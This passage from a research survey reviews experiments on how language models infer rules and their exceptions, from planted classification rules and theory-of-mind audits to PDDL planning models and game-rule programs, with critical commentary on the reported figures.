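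Another test supplied a faulty version of the rule, which allowed one level too many for each relevant attribute. The examples in the prompt contradicted this version, so a model could have used them to correct it. Success fell to between 31% and 97% for AND rules and to 38% or less for OR rules. If a person suggests a slightly over-broad rule to such a model and asks it to check the data, the model may just repeat the suggestion.

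Asking the models to reason before stating the rule, or to criticise and revise their first attempt, did not reliably help. The resulting rules classified 47% to 59% of new items correctly. The prompt asked for only a few sentences of reasoning, which is hardly enough to compare seven attributes across 200 examples. All four models date from 2024 or January 2025. A current model can reason at far greater length or write a short program that applies the methods above, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

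Training made a much larger difference. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, about a tenth the size of the largest model they had tested, on 3,000 invented m-of-K rules. They trained one version only to state rules and another both to state rules and to predict labels. They then tested both versions on new rules, including AND and OR rules, which were not in the training data.

| Extra training | m-of-K: predictions / rules correct | AND: predictions / rules correct | OR: predictions / rules correct |
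|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% / 0% | 72% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% / 96% | 50% / 95% | 51% / 96% |
| Both | 98% / 97% | 97% / 94% | 99% / 98% |

A small model learned to state the rules without writing out its reasoning first, so the original failure was not a fixed limit of models of this kind. Every test used the same kinds of attributes, levels and answer format, so the model may have learned a method that works only for this family of rules.

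The version trained only to state rules stated about 96% of them correctly but predicted no better than chance, so a correct rule is not proof of competence. Liu and colleagues don't explain why its predictions became so poor. The narrow training may simply have damaged its ability to answer prediction questions.

### Answers borrowed from similar examples

A model can predict well without a rule by adapting the answer from a similar case. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied this with rules that transform short lists of numbers. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7]. A model with this example in its prompt could guess that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7] without working out the complete rule.

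Li and colleagues tested whether models rely on examples close to the question by varying how close the examples were. They gave GPT-4o five examples, each a list of five numbers and its transformed version. It answered 66% of the questions correctly when the examples were chosen at random, 84% when every number in the examples was within 1 of its counterpart in the question, and 49% when every number was further away. Close examples clearly helped, but GPT-4o didn't depend on them alone, because it could not have got five numbers right 49% of the time by guessing.

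Close examples also helped mainly with nearby inputs. Li and colleagues took questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly when given close examples, then tested it on other inputs under the same rule. In one setting, it got more than 90% right when the inputs were within 1 of the original question. Its accuracy declined for more distant inputs, and in another setting it was only about 50% over the whole range. A user who tries a few similar cases could easily conclude that the model has understood the rule.

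Stating the rule was harder than predicting outputs here too. For lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated 41% of the rules correctly and predicted 68% of the outputs, while Claude 3.5 stated 44% and predicted 79%. To test whether predictions were just easier to guess, Li and colleagues altered one of the three examples so that it broke the rule. The predictions were not just lucky guesses, because GPT-4o's success rate then fell by similar proportions in both tasks, 74% for rules and 77% for predictions, and lucky guesses would not have depended so much on the examples.

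Li and colleagues also added examples one at a time, and found that models usually predicted a given output correctly before they could state the rule. They concluded that the predictions didn't rest on a rule. That doesn't follow, because even a perfect reasoner would often know the answer before the rule, since several rules may fit the examples and all give the same answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the examples determined the answers to 82.4% of the test questions before they determined the rule. Li and colleagues also didn't check that their examples left only one possible rule, so some of the rules they marked as wrong may have fitted everything in the prompt.

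Part of the gap also seems to come from unfamiliarity with the task. When the prompt included five solved problems, GPT-4o's success at stating list rules rose from 46% to 63%, while its prediction accuracy stayed at 76%. This fits the training results for Qwen2.5-7B and means that the size of the gap depends a good deal on the prompt.

### A rule with a planted exception

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) included rules with exceptions in *Hero's Journey*, a text-based adventure game. In one task, the player has to buy the right weapon to defeat a guardian. The guardian's class normally determines the size of the weapon. For example, a ranger requires a standard weapon and a captain a colossal one. But if the guardian also has the role of chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon), only a "great" weapon works, whatever the guardian's class. The player reads accounts of earlier fights, which show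 all three classes in ordinary roles but only two of them as chirurgeons. In the test, the player fights two guardians of the third class, one a chirurgeon and the other in an ordinary role.

Six models played 20 versions of this task, and seven people played one version. A good player should need only one attempt per fight. For a successful fight, Zheng, Misra and colleagues calculate efficiency as

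$$\frac{n/t - 1}{n - 1}$$

where n is the number of options, here four weapons, and t is the attempt on which the player succeeded. Success at the first attempt gives 1, and success at the last gives 0. The score for play multiplies average efficiency by the share of fights won. Another language model rated the player's statement of the rule, with half marks for a partly correct one.

| Player | Play | Stated rule |
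|---|---|---|
| People | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.00 |

A player who knew the size for each class but had missed the exception would win the ordinary fight at once, fail at first against the chirurgeon, and then try the other three weapons in random order. By the formula, this player's play score would average about 0.57. Gemini scored 0.60, about what one would expect from a model that never noticed the exception. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.83, which is too high for that, so it must often have acted on the exception, but its statements of the rule earned less than half marks.

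The marks for stated rules don't show how often a model left out the exception, because a score of 0.42 could come from a few perfect answers or from many partly correct ones. The judge also graded only the structure of the rule, so an answer stating that one role overrides the class could earn full marks even if it named the wrong weapon. Zheng, Misra and colleagues limited each reply to 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, which leaves little room for reasoning. The same models might have done considerably better with a higher limit.

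Across eight tasks with different kinds of rules, the models that stated a rule better also tended to play better. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For people it was 0.85. The correlation for models is weak evidence that they used the rules they stated, because each data point is one model's average on one task, and stronger models may do both better. For tasks in which the rule determined which steps to take rather than which weapon to buy, the correlation was only 0.36, which could be due to chance.

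Removing some of the accounts of earlier fights was a better test. In four of the eight tasks, including the one with the chirurgeon, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B generally improved until the accounts were just sufficient to determine the rule. Doubling the number of accounts after that didn't help. A player who works out the rule would show the same pattern. In another task, the class determined whether the guardian's role governed the weapon's size or its colour. Performance in that task peaked while the accounts were still incomplete, and it followed the odds of success for someone who copies a weapon from the accounts at random.

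### When the model chooses the examples

In all these experiments, somebody else chose the examples, but in Jhaveri and colleagues' guessing game about three numbers, the models had to choose their own. In all eleven set-ups, including six that let the model reason first, the models preferred triples that fitted their current guess. Only 12% to 42% of the triples they proposed conflicted with the guess. Without advice on how to test, the models found between 6% and 73% of the hidden rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

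Set-ups in which the model ran more tests that its own guess ruled out were usually more successful, but this explains only part of the difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, although the share of such tests fell from about a third to about an eighth.

Jhaveri and colleagues, citing a 1987 paper by Klayman and Ha, acknowledge that testing cases that fit the guess isn't always a mistake. If the guess is "three even numbers" and the hidden rule is "three even numbers in increasing order", the triple 6, 4, 2 fits the guess, and the answer "no" shows that the guess is missing a condition.

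The hidden rules in the game were mostly broad, so the typical wrong guess was too narrow. The results show that models often fail to discover that a rule covers more than they thought, but give much less evidence about whether models would find the exception missing from "all metals are solid at room temperature".

Better testing habits also helped in a second game, where the models had to work out which objects switch on a machine and what rule it follows, such as needing any one of them or all of them. When the prompt told Qwen3-32B to choose tests that were the opposite of earlier ones in some respect, its success rate rose from 57% to 86%.

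### From planted rules to ordinary knowledge

Experimenters who plant a rule can run tests that are impossible with real knowledge. Liu and colleagues could list every rival rule, so they could tell whether a model had made a mistake or had too little evidence. Zheng, Misra and colleagues could withhold some of the evidence and measure the effect. Neither method works for the rule about metals, because no one can list all the alternatives to it or easily find out how often a model's training text mentioned mercury.

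Ordinary text, unlike planted examples, also often states the rule itself. The planted experiments gave models no such statement to repeat, so they can't show how often models repeat a faulty one. This difference may also explain why the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested showed the reverse of the usual gap, defining well-known concepts correctly but misjudging examples.

Exceptions are also easier to notice in a planted experiment, because they can be much more common there than in real text. The chirurgeon appeared in two of the seven relevant accounts in *Hero's Journey*, and half of Liu and colleagues' examples were harmful items. In a text about metals, much less than half will be about liquid ones.

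However, planted rules deprive a model of knowledge that could help it. The rules in *Hero's Journey* were deliberately arbitrary, and replacing words such as "ranger" with nonsense syllables made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini. Real rules are connected to other facts. A model that has learned the melting points of metals could use them to correct a rule about metals, but it has no such facts for checking a rule about invented weapons.

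In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 learned only the distances and directions between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". When asked which city a name stood for, it had to combine this planted evidence with what it already knew about geography, and it gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56% of the time. But the answer was a single fact, not a rule with conditions, and the training data contained only relevant examples. The experimenters point out that ordinary text includes many irrelevant documents, which could make such inferences harder, but is also more varied, which could make them easier.

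Even the type of error may not carry over. The models in Liu and colleagues' study mostly added attributes that didn't matter, which tends to make an AND rule too narrow. "All metals are solid at room temperature" is too broad, because it lacks a necessary condition.

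## Searching for counterexamples to rules that models write

A tester can refute a model's rule with a counterexample even if there is no correct rule to compare it with, as may be the case when no experimenter has planted one. A large supply of cases with known answers makes a counterexample easier to find.

In *CogRSI* (November 2026), Zheng and colleagues audited 573 rules that a language model had written about what characters in a story know. Of the rules that the audit could classify as valid or invalid, 86.7% were invalid, although sets of these rules had helped the model answer questions about stories.

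### How the model wrote its rules

Zheng and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model, and switched off its ability to reason at length before answering. It practised on ExploreToM, a program that generates stories in which people move and alter objects, and questions about who believes what. After each set of 80 questions, the model read a few of its own mistakes and proposed a new rule or a change to an old one. So it inferred its rules from examples, though it could also draw on what it had learned about people during its training.

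A program then tested each proposed rule on 240 more questions. It kept a rule if accuracy rose by more than 1 or 3 percentage points, depending on the version of the experiment. Some versions also considered 96 pairs of stories that differed in one fact, such as whether a character watched an event or had left. The audit covered both the rejected rules and the ones the program kept. Nobody had told the model what makes a rule valid, so it had no special reason to avoid exceptions.

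### Finding a counterexample by computer

The audit takes place in a formal one-room world. Besides coming and going, sleeping, peeking and whispering, characters can move an object or change its appearance, and a whisper about where it is may be true or false. A program works out who perceives each event and what everyone believes afterwards. Zheng and colleagues generated 6,000 small worlds of this kind, with about 85,000 questions. A simple one might go like this:

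| Event | Who perceives it | Where Ben believes the key is |
|---|---|---|
| Anna puts the key in the drawer | Anna and Ben | Drawer |
| Ben falls asleep | Anna and Ben | Drawer |
| Anna moves the key to the box | Anna | Drawer |
| Ben wakes up | Anna and Ben | Drawer |

The rule "a character who was present knows what happened" implies that Ben knows the key is in the box, because he never left the room. But he slept through the move and will look in the drawer. Adding "and was awake" would fix the rule for Ben, but it would still have exceptions, because a character who is awake can miss what two others whisper.

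Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-122B each translated the rules into code without being told which ones the program had kept. A rule counted as invalid if both translations gave the same wrong answer to any question.

| Verdict | First run | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 165 | 286 |
| Valid | 29 | 44 |
| Ambiguous (the translations disagree, or one is missing) | 270 | 84 |
| Vacuous (the rule almost never applies) | 109 | 159 |
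| Invalid as a share of invalid and valid rules | 85.1% | 86.7% |

The two columns differ because one translator hit a length limit on 253 rules in the first run. Zheng and colleagues repeated those translations with a higher limit, which changed the verdict on at least 186 rules. The share of invalid rules hardly changed, so the result doesn't seem to depend on which rules the translators finished.

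The 86.7% share of invalid rules leaves out the 243 ambiguous or vacuous rules. If all 84 ambiguous rules were counted as valid, the share would fall to 69%. Invalid rules make up half of all 573 rules, but leaving out the vacuous ones seems fair because a rule that almost never applies is hardly a success.

The 86.7% of rules counted as invalid includes plainly false rules as well as rules that lack a condition. According to one rule that the program kept, a character who missed an object's last move will search where the object actually is. This is wrong in the most ordinary case, where the character looks in the old place. A rule counts as invalid whether it fails once or half the time.

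### What the translators may have missed

The main example that Zheng and colleagues give is a rule about what one character, A, thinks another character, B, knows. In their summary, A believes that B knows the result of an event if B was present. Both translators may have misread this example. Their translations gave "yes" even when B was asleep, but the correct answer was "no".

The full rule, however, ends "unless A has specific reason to doubt B's perception". Many readers would count B's being asleep as such a reason. On that reading, the rule is correct about the sleeper, and its fault is vagueness. Other rules don't allow such a reading. Under one that the program kept, B need not have consciously witnessed the event, because "mere presence suffices". Some of the 286 verdicts may therefore be too harsh, but there would have to be many such misreadings for most of the rules to be valid.

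The figure also comes from one small domain and mainly one model, which wrote its rules without reasoning first. A stronger model that had time to check its rules might do much better. Zheng and colleagues describe the expert-written principle as correct, but they didn't run the audit on it, so the result doesn't show that models write worse rules than people do.

### Situations missing from the practice stories

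No character in ExploreToM ever sleeps, so no practice question could contradict the rule about characters who were present. ExploreToM also has no private whispers, lies or peeking, so practice questions could not expose rules that fail in those situations. Of the 286 invalid rules, 116 fail only in these kinds of situations.

It is fair to test the rules on situations that weren't in the examples given to the model, because the rules aren't limited to stories in which everyone is awake. The model's training surely covered the fact that sleeping people miss things, so the model could have added that condition without being given an example.

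The objection applies to fewer than half of the failures, since the other 170 invalid rules fail in situations that the practice stories do contain. If the audit had left out sleep, whispers, lies and peeking, it would still have found counterexamples to about 52% of the same 330 rules.

### How a false rule can be useful

Changes in accuracy did not show which rules were valid. In the trials, the valid rules lowered accuracy by 1.22 percentage points on average and the invalid rules by 1.47, a difference well within chance. Accuracy fell on average in both groups because most proposals didn't help.

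Suppose that someone keeps only the rules whose accuracy gain exceeds some threshold. Let a be the share of valid rules that this filter rejects, and b the share of invalid rules that it accepts. A perfect filter has a + b = 0, and a useless one, such as accepting everything, has a + b = 1. Zheng and colleagues calculate from the overlap between the two groups that

$$a + b \geq 0.84$$

for any filter that uses the gain alone. When they applied the 3-point threshold to all the proposals, 28 rules with a clear verdict passed, and only 3 of them were valid. The pairs of stories didn't help to weed out false rules either.

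Yet the rules were useful. Besides the gains on pairs of stories, they raised average accuracy on eight broader tests from 70.1% to between 71.5% and 71.9%, depending on the version. The experts' principle did better on those tests, at 73.1%.

Zheng and colleagues report that deleting the condition at the start of each rule, or swapping these conditions between rules, made almost no difference, and they take this as evidence that the model treats the rules only as hints. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the rules repeat their condition in the second half. For example, if a rule begins "when B was present" and continues "if B was present, assume that B knows", deleting the first part removes very little.

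The stories that refute a rule provide better evidence, and in these the model usually kept its correct answer. The false rules still did some harm, since they turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of these stories, compared with 2.8% of randomly chosen stories.

### Keeping rules that have a good record

*CogRSI* judged a proposal by the model's overall accuracy. A more direct method is to keep a record for each rule. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, did this with a method called Hypotheses-to-Theories. In one experiment, GPT-4 worked out how two members of a family are related and stated a rule at every step, such as "brother's son is nephew". It mostly recalled these rules from training. The researchers then calculated each rule's confidence:

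$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{correct answers in which the rule occurs}}{\text{all answers in which the rule occurs}}$$

GPT-4's rules about family relationships stayed in the collection only if they occurred at least twice and reached a confidence of about 0.7. For sums in base 9 and base 11, a confidence of 0.3 was enough. Such low thresholds make some sense because an answer takes several steps, and a correct rule can end up with low confidence if GPT-4 makes mistakes elsewhere in the same answers.

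But these thresholds also let through rules with exceptions. Zhu and colleagues point out that a grandmother's daughter can be one's mother or aunt. If the rule "grandmother's daughter is mother" appeared in ten answers and eight of them were correct, it would still pass. Even the worked examples in their prompt include "daughter's uncle is brother", although a daughter's uncle can also be a brother-in-law.

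With the collected rules in its prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 64.3% on family relations and from 57.4% to 78.4% on sums. When the researchers replaced the rules' conclusions with random ones, accuracy fell to 9.9% and 23.7%. GPT-4 therefore relied on the content of these rules, and rules that are usually right helped far more than rules that are usually wrong. The *CogRSI* result is consistent with this, because Zheng and colleagues changed only the conditions of their rules, not the conclusions.

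A stricter threshold would remove more of the rules whose exceptions appear in practice, but not the rule about characters who were present, because that rule could hold in every story tested if none of them included a sleeping character.

### Writing only the exception

A model can also receive the general rule and write only the missing exception. Batzoglou, in *ABD* (2026), gave eleven models 600 problems of this type. The problems use letters for properties and relations, but one of them could be about an office in which anyone who supervises a trainee is supposed to be certified. The prompt describes several small worlds, each with about ten people, in which some supervisors aren't certified. The model has to write one exception condition E that makes the rule true in all of these worlds:

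$$\forall x\,\bigl(A(x) \wedge \neg E(x) \rightarrow B(x)\bigr)$$

A(x) stands for "x supervises a trainee" and B(x) for "x is certified". Each problem limits which properties and relations the exception condition E may mention. If E misses an uncertified supervisor, the rule is still too broad. If E also covers certified supervisors, the rule becomes too narrow, and if E covers everyone, the rule is true but vacuous. A solver therefore checks whether the rule holds and counts how many exceptions E makes beyond the minimum needed to make the rule true in each world.

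The models inferred their conditions from the worlds in the prompt. Batzoglou then tested these conditions on five new worlds from the same generator. The table gives the results for six of the stronger models.

| Model | Rule holds in all the given worlds | Rule holds in all five new worlds | Average length of a working condition, in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 14.7 |
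| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 61.5% | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 65.9 |

Most of these models nearly always found a condition that fitted the worlds they were shown, but many of the conditions failed in other worlds. The drop is partly due to requiring a condition to work in all five worlds, a strict standard but a necessary one for anyone who wants a rule without exceptions. If failures are independent, a condition with a 91% chance of working in any one world has only a 62% chance of working in all five.

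Missing information made the drop larger. When the worlds listed every fact, the first four models in the table found conditions that worked in all the new worlds in 85–88% of problems. When some facts were unknown and the rule had to hold however they turned out, the same models succeeded in only 49–70%.

The conditions also covered too many people. These four models made 1 to 1.6 more exceptions per world than the minimum in the given worlds, and 2.2 to 2.6 more in the new worlds. The minimum is a demanding comparison because it allows different exceptions in each world, and a single condition may not be able to match it.

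GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum in the given worlds, with 0.42 extra exceptions, but its conditions were several times longer than most. Batzoglou attributes the length to lists of special cases that fit only the worlds in the prompt. Of GPT-5.4's conditions that worked in the given worlds, 28.5% also worked in the new ones. Across models, in problems that several had solved, 28% of conditions longer than the one used to generate the problem also worked in the new worlds, compared with 85% of the others.

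These models date from early 2026 or before, but those with a reasoning mode could reason at length, so hasty answers don't fully explain the failures. A current model that could run the solver itself would probably find more conditions that work in the given worlds, but it would still have to choose one that also works in worlds it hasn't seen.

Repairing a rule one counterexample at a time can lead to the same long lists. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models repeatedly proposed counterexamples to a definition and repaired it. The definitions grew longer and more list-like without becoming more accurate. Another model judged 48% of the counterexamples valid at the start and 9% by the fiftieth round, so many of the repairs were probably unnecessary. Batzoglou's solver can't produce invalid counterexamples like these, and Zheng and colleagues' program can't either, as long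 as the translations are right.

### Why reviewers accepted 87% of another set of rules

Human reviewers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, had Qwen3-32B write rules for telling apart similar product categories, such as women's Western wear and women's ethnic wear. The model inferred the rules from products it had put in the wrong category. All three authors then reviewed the same 50 rules from the catalogue of Flipkart, an online shop. They rejected any rule that was incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful, and accepted 87.3% on average.

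This is almost exactly the share of rules that the *CogRSI* audit found invalid, but the two figures measure different things. The reviewers judged whether a rule correctly and usefully distinguished two categories, after seeing up to five sample products from each and a few of the model's earlier mistakes. A rule with uncommon exceptions could easily pass. If it failed for 5% of products, it would still have about a 60% chance of classifying all ten products in a random sample correctly. In the audit, a single shared error among 85,000 questions was enough to make a rule invalid, and many of those questions involved situations the model had never practised on.

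The rule that a character who was present knows what happened would probably pass this kind of review. Reviewers who read ten stories from ExploreToM would see no sleeping characters, so they would reject the rule only if they thought of sleep themselves. Reviewers could therefore accept 87% of a set of rules even if 87% of the rules in that set were invalid. The reviewers' standard is reasonable for sorting clothes in a catalogue, where an exception only puts a few dresses on the wrong page.

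The acceptance rate also has weaknesses. The reviewers had built the system they were judging, and the average doesn't show how many rules all three accepted. About 19 of the 150 judgments were rejections, which could fall on as few as 7 rules or as many as 19, so all three reviewers accepted between 31 and 43 of the 50 rules. Gupta and colleagues warn that better classification doesn't prove any individual rule correct, and they recommend that experts approve the rules before anyone uses them where mistakes have serious consequences.

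## When an action is possible: planning domains and games

A planner uses only rules about when each action is possible and what it changes, and it applies them as written. A set of these rules for one setting, such as a household or a parcel service, is called a planning model. Language models can write planning models, as well as programs that contain the rules of a game.

### One action and one missing condition

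In PDDL, the standard planning language, a rule for the robot at the locked door could look like this:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?d - door ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?d) (locked ?d) (holding ?k))
  :effect (not (locked ?d)))
```

The names with question marks stand for any door and any key, and the precondition contains the three conditions from the earlier example. After the action, the door is no longer locked, and everything not listed in the effect stays the same. This version works for a building with one door and one key. With several keys it would be over-broad, because it would let any key unlock any door.

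Suppose that the robot is in the hall, the key is on a desk, and the goal is an unlocked door. The plan depends on the precondition:

| Precondition | Shortest plan |
|---|---|
| Correct | Go to the desk, pick up the key, go to the door, unlock it |
| "Holding the key" left out | Go to the door, unlock it |
| "Light on" added | The correct plan, plus a trip to the light switch |

According to the faulty rules, the second plan reaches the goal, but in reality the robot arrives at the door with an empty gripper and can't do anything. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will make this mistake whenever the robot isn't already holding the key, because skipping the key always saves steps. The extra condition about the light is less harmful. It makes the robot take a detour, or leaves the planner without a plan if the light is broken.

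A mistake in a rule about an action's effects can make later steps in the plan fail. If the rule for picking up a key doesn't include that the gripper is now full, the planner may have the robot pick up another key while it is still holding the first.

### What GPT-4 left out in 2023

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write planning models for three settings. Graduate students with expertise in PDDL then corrected the models.

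| Setting | Actions | Parameters, preconditions and effects after correction | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics (delivering parcels) | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyreworld (changing a wheel) | 13 | 108 | 4 |

Three of the 59 corrections fixed PDDL syntax. The other 56 fixed factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. The experts could also remove irrelevant preconditions, so a correction doesn't always mean that a rule was too broad.

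In one omission, GPT-4's rule for picking up an object from a piece of furniture didn't require that nothing be stacked on top of the object. GPT-4 could have expressed this condition with vocabulary from the action for stacking things. Without the condition, a planner could have the robot pull a plate from the bottom of a pile.

The prompt described some of the constraints on each action, and GPT-4 had to supply the rest from its own knowledge. The 53 household corrections therefore include both failures to apply the constraints it was given and failures to supply the missing ones. In a separate run, the prompt contained only minimal descriptions, such as "this action enables the robot to use a microwave to heat food", and GPT-4's household model had about 45 errors. The experts applied an easier standard in that run, judging only whether the preconditions and effects connected the actions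 properly, so the lower count doesn't show that GPT-4 did better with less information.

The low counts for Logistics and Tyreworld may be partly due to memorization, because both come from a planning competition whose files are public. Hu and colleagues tested for memorization when they built their *Text2World* benchmark. They gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a planning model, had it write the rest, and measured the overlap with the original. The average overlap rate was 0.47 for planning models from earlier studies, including that of Guan and colleagues, and 0.04 for *Text2World*. A language model that reproduces a published file can give the right preconditions without being able to work them out for a new robot.

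### Told or not told

In *Text2World*, Hu and colleagues tested language models with two kinds of description, abstract and concrete. For unlocking a door, the abstract description mentions only a robot, a door and a key of a specific shape. The concrete one adds conditions, such as that the robot must be holding the key and that the key must match the lock. Comparing the results separates the conditions a model supplies from those it only has to copy.

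When GPT-4o had up to three attempts to fix syntax errors, its average F1 for preconditions was 0.56 with abstract descriptions and 0.65 with concrete ones, which spell out the preconditions. These averages count a planning model with a syntax error as zero, and about a quarter of GPT-4o's models still had one with either type of description. Without those models, the averages work out at about 0.75 and 0.87. GPT-4o could therefore supply many of the preconditions itself, but it didn't fully match the reference even when the prompt stated them.

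Hu and colleagues also classified the mistakes Claude 3.5 Sonnet made when given two worked examples and abstract descriptions. Only 24 of its 101 planning models were correct. Another 12 had syntax errors, and the remaining 65 contained 91 errors of meaning, including 27 missing or incorrect preconditions and 10 superfluous ones. Over-broad rules therefore seem to have been more common than over-narrow ones, but this isn't certain because the group of 27 doesn't separate missing conditions from wrong ones. Nine of the 91 differences counted as errors were only differences in form that didn't change the meaning.

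Reliability also depends on the kind of condition. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave 18 language models household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each task's prompt contained the starting situation, the goal, and the names and parameters of the relevant actions. The models had to supply the actions' preconditions and effects from their own knowledge.

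When listing an action's preconditions, the models tended to include too few object states, such as whether a cabinet is open, and too many spatial relations, such as whether one thing is on top of another. The same rule could therefore be too broad because it doesn't require the cabinet to be open, and too narrow because it requires the robot to be in a particular spot. When listing effects, the models tended to include too many object states and too few spatial relations.

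Conditions about holding things, such as having to hold a toothbrush to brush your teeth, were among the hardest. In VirtualHome, the seven models that Li and colleagues examined in detail had F1 scores of only 0.03 to 0.12 on tasks that depend on this kind of relation. In BEHAVIOR, the scores were 0.53 to 0.84, so the low scores may reflect VirtualHome's reference rules as much as the models.

Li and colleagues also measured how often a planner could find a plan using the model's rules. In VirtualHome, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest success rate of all 18 models, 91.9%, but its F1 for preconditions and effects was only 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the best model. Any plan the planner found counted as a success, even if it would have failed in the simulator, as it would if the robot tried to unlock the door without the key. Leaving out preconditions can therefore improve a model's success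 rate, because an action with fewer conditions is easier to fit into a plan.

### Finding the mistake and repairing it

GPT-4 could already correct a rule when someone explained what was wrong with it. Guan and colleagues needed 59 messages in ordinary English to get it to fix all 56 factual errors. In one message, they pointed out that an item can no longer be picked up after the robot mashes it. With the corrected rules, a planner solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the logistics tasks. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, it solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks.

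The experts had to find the errors first, and language models were poor at that. In Hu and colleagues' comparison with human judges, the language model's verdicts on planning models were right 55% of the time, little better than chance, and it detected only 45% of the errors. Its prompt included an example of an error to look for, a missing precondition for unlocking a door.

Newer language models are much better at a related task, repairing damaged planning models. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested this in August 2026. When given only the names of actions and conditions, GPT-4o, from 2024, had an F1 of 0.38, less than half that of GLM 5.2, from June 2026.

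The table compares results with and without the test plans in the prompt, for all five models from 2026 that ran both ways with extra reasoning. Each cell gives the result without the plans first.

| Model | Precision of repairs | Recall of repairs | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 82% / 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.61 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 65% / 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 72% / 81% |
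| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.44 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.58 | 52% / 75% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 36% / 50% |

With the test plans, every model passed more tests and made a smaller share of needless edits, but also missed more of the real damage. A likely reason is that the models focused on making the tests pass and overlooked faults that no plan exposed. If so, users who supply test plans should also ask for faults that the plans don't reveal. The differences for GLM 5.2 and Mistral Small 4 are small, though, and each language model had only one run on each of 12 planning models. Two models from 2025 did much worse with the tests. Qwen3-32B, for instance, went from passing 58% of tests to passing 11%.

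These results may not carry over to a new machine with unfamiliar controls. The 12 planning models come from public competitions, so the language models may have seen the undamaged versions in training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher also left out one planning model because its names are deliberately misleading. That was reasonable for a test of whether language models can use names, but it means the scores apply only where the names are helpful.

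### Game rules as programs

Moves in games have preconditions too. For example, a chess player may castle only if the king hasn't moved. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn the rules of ten games into Python programs. Each program works out which moves are legal, what a move changes and when the game ends. A separate search program uses this program to look ahead and choose moves.

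The prompt contained the written rules and records of five games played with random moves, so the model was mostly extracting rules, although it could also use what it knew about games such as tic-tac-toe. The experimenters ran each program the model wrote on the recorded games and returned any errors to the model for correction. The model produced a correct program for each of the five games without hidden information, including two that the experimenters had invented.

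Games with hidden information were harder. After 500 calls to the model, the programs for the card game gin rummy still made many errors. On new games, they were right about 79% of the time according to the paper's text and 75% according to its table. Lehrach and colleagues suspect the cause is the scoring, which has several stages and special cases. The programs for the other four games passed every test from the recorded games. On new games, the programs for one game were still perfect, but those for the other three were wrong in 0.2% to 1.9% of the checks, even though the prompt had included the full rules.

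### A rule that random games rarely reveal

Even with an error rate of 1%, a program that searches for good moves may run into the errors again and again. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tests this possibility with a small chess-like game on a 5×5 board with one added rule. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, instead of the game being a draw. The added rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), but when both sides searched ahead for good moves, 43% of games lasted all 100 moves.

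Aguilar Martín left the added rule out of the prompt and had GPT-5.4-mini write the program from the remaining rules and about 40 random games. The program passed if it reproduced every move of those same games. In effect, it contained the over-broad rule that any game still undecided after 100 moves is a draw. As with any random test, the sample can miss the exception. The chance that 40 games all fail to reveal the missing rule is

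$$(1-0.0253)^{40} \approx 0.36$$

and it would take 117 games to bring it below 5%.

In 10 of 20 attempts, the added rule decided at least one of the sampled games, and none of the programs from those attempts passed. Of the other 10 programs, 9 passed with a perfect score. A search program using one of the 9 then played against an opponent with the true rules. It scored 34.5% on average, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.9% when both sides had the true rules. Programs written from the complete rules scored 47.1%, so the missing rule accounts for most of the drop in score.

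The paper's headline figure is smaller and comes from a program that Aguilar Martín wrote by hand, identical to the true game except for the missing rule. Over 2,400 games, the program scored 40.4%, and the true rules scored 49.5%. The difference of about 9 percentage points is the effect of the missing rule alone, separate from any other mistakes that GPT-5.4-mini made. A version of the program without the rule was still right about more than 98% of the positions that came up in its own search.

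The experiment shows that an over-broad rule can pass a test on random cases and that a planner can then keep relying on it. It doesn't show that GPT-5.4-mini forgets rules, because the prompt never mentioned the missing rule.

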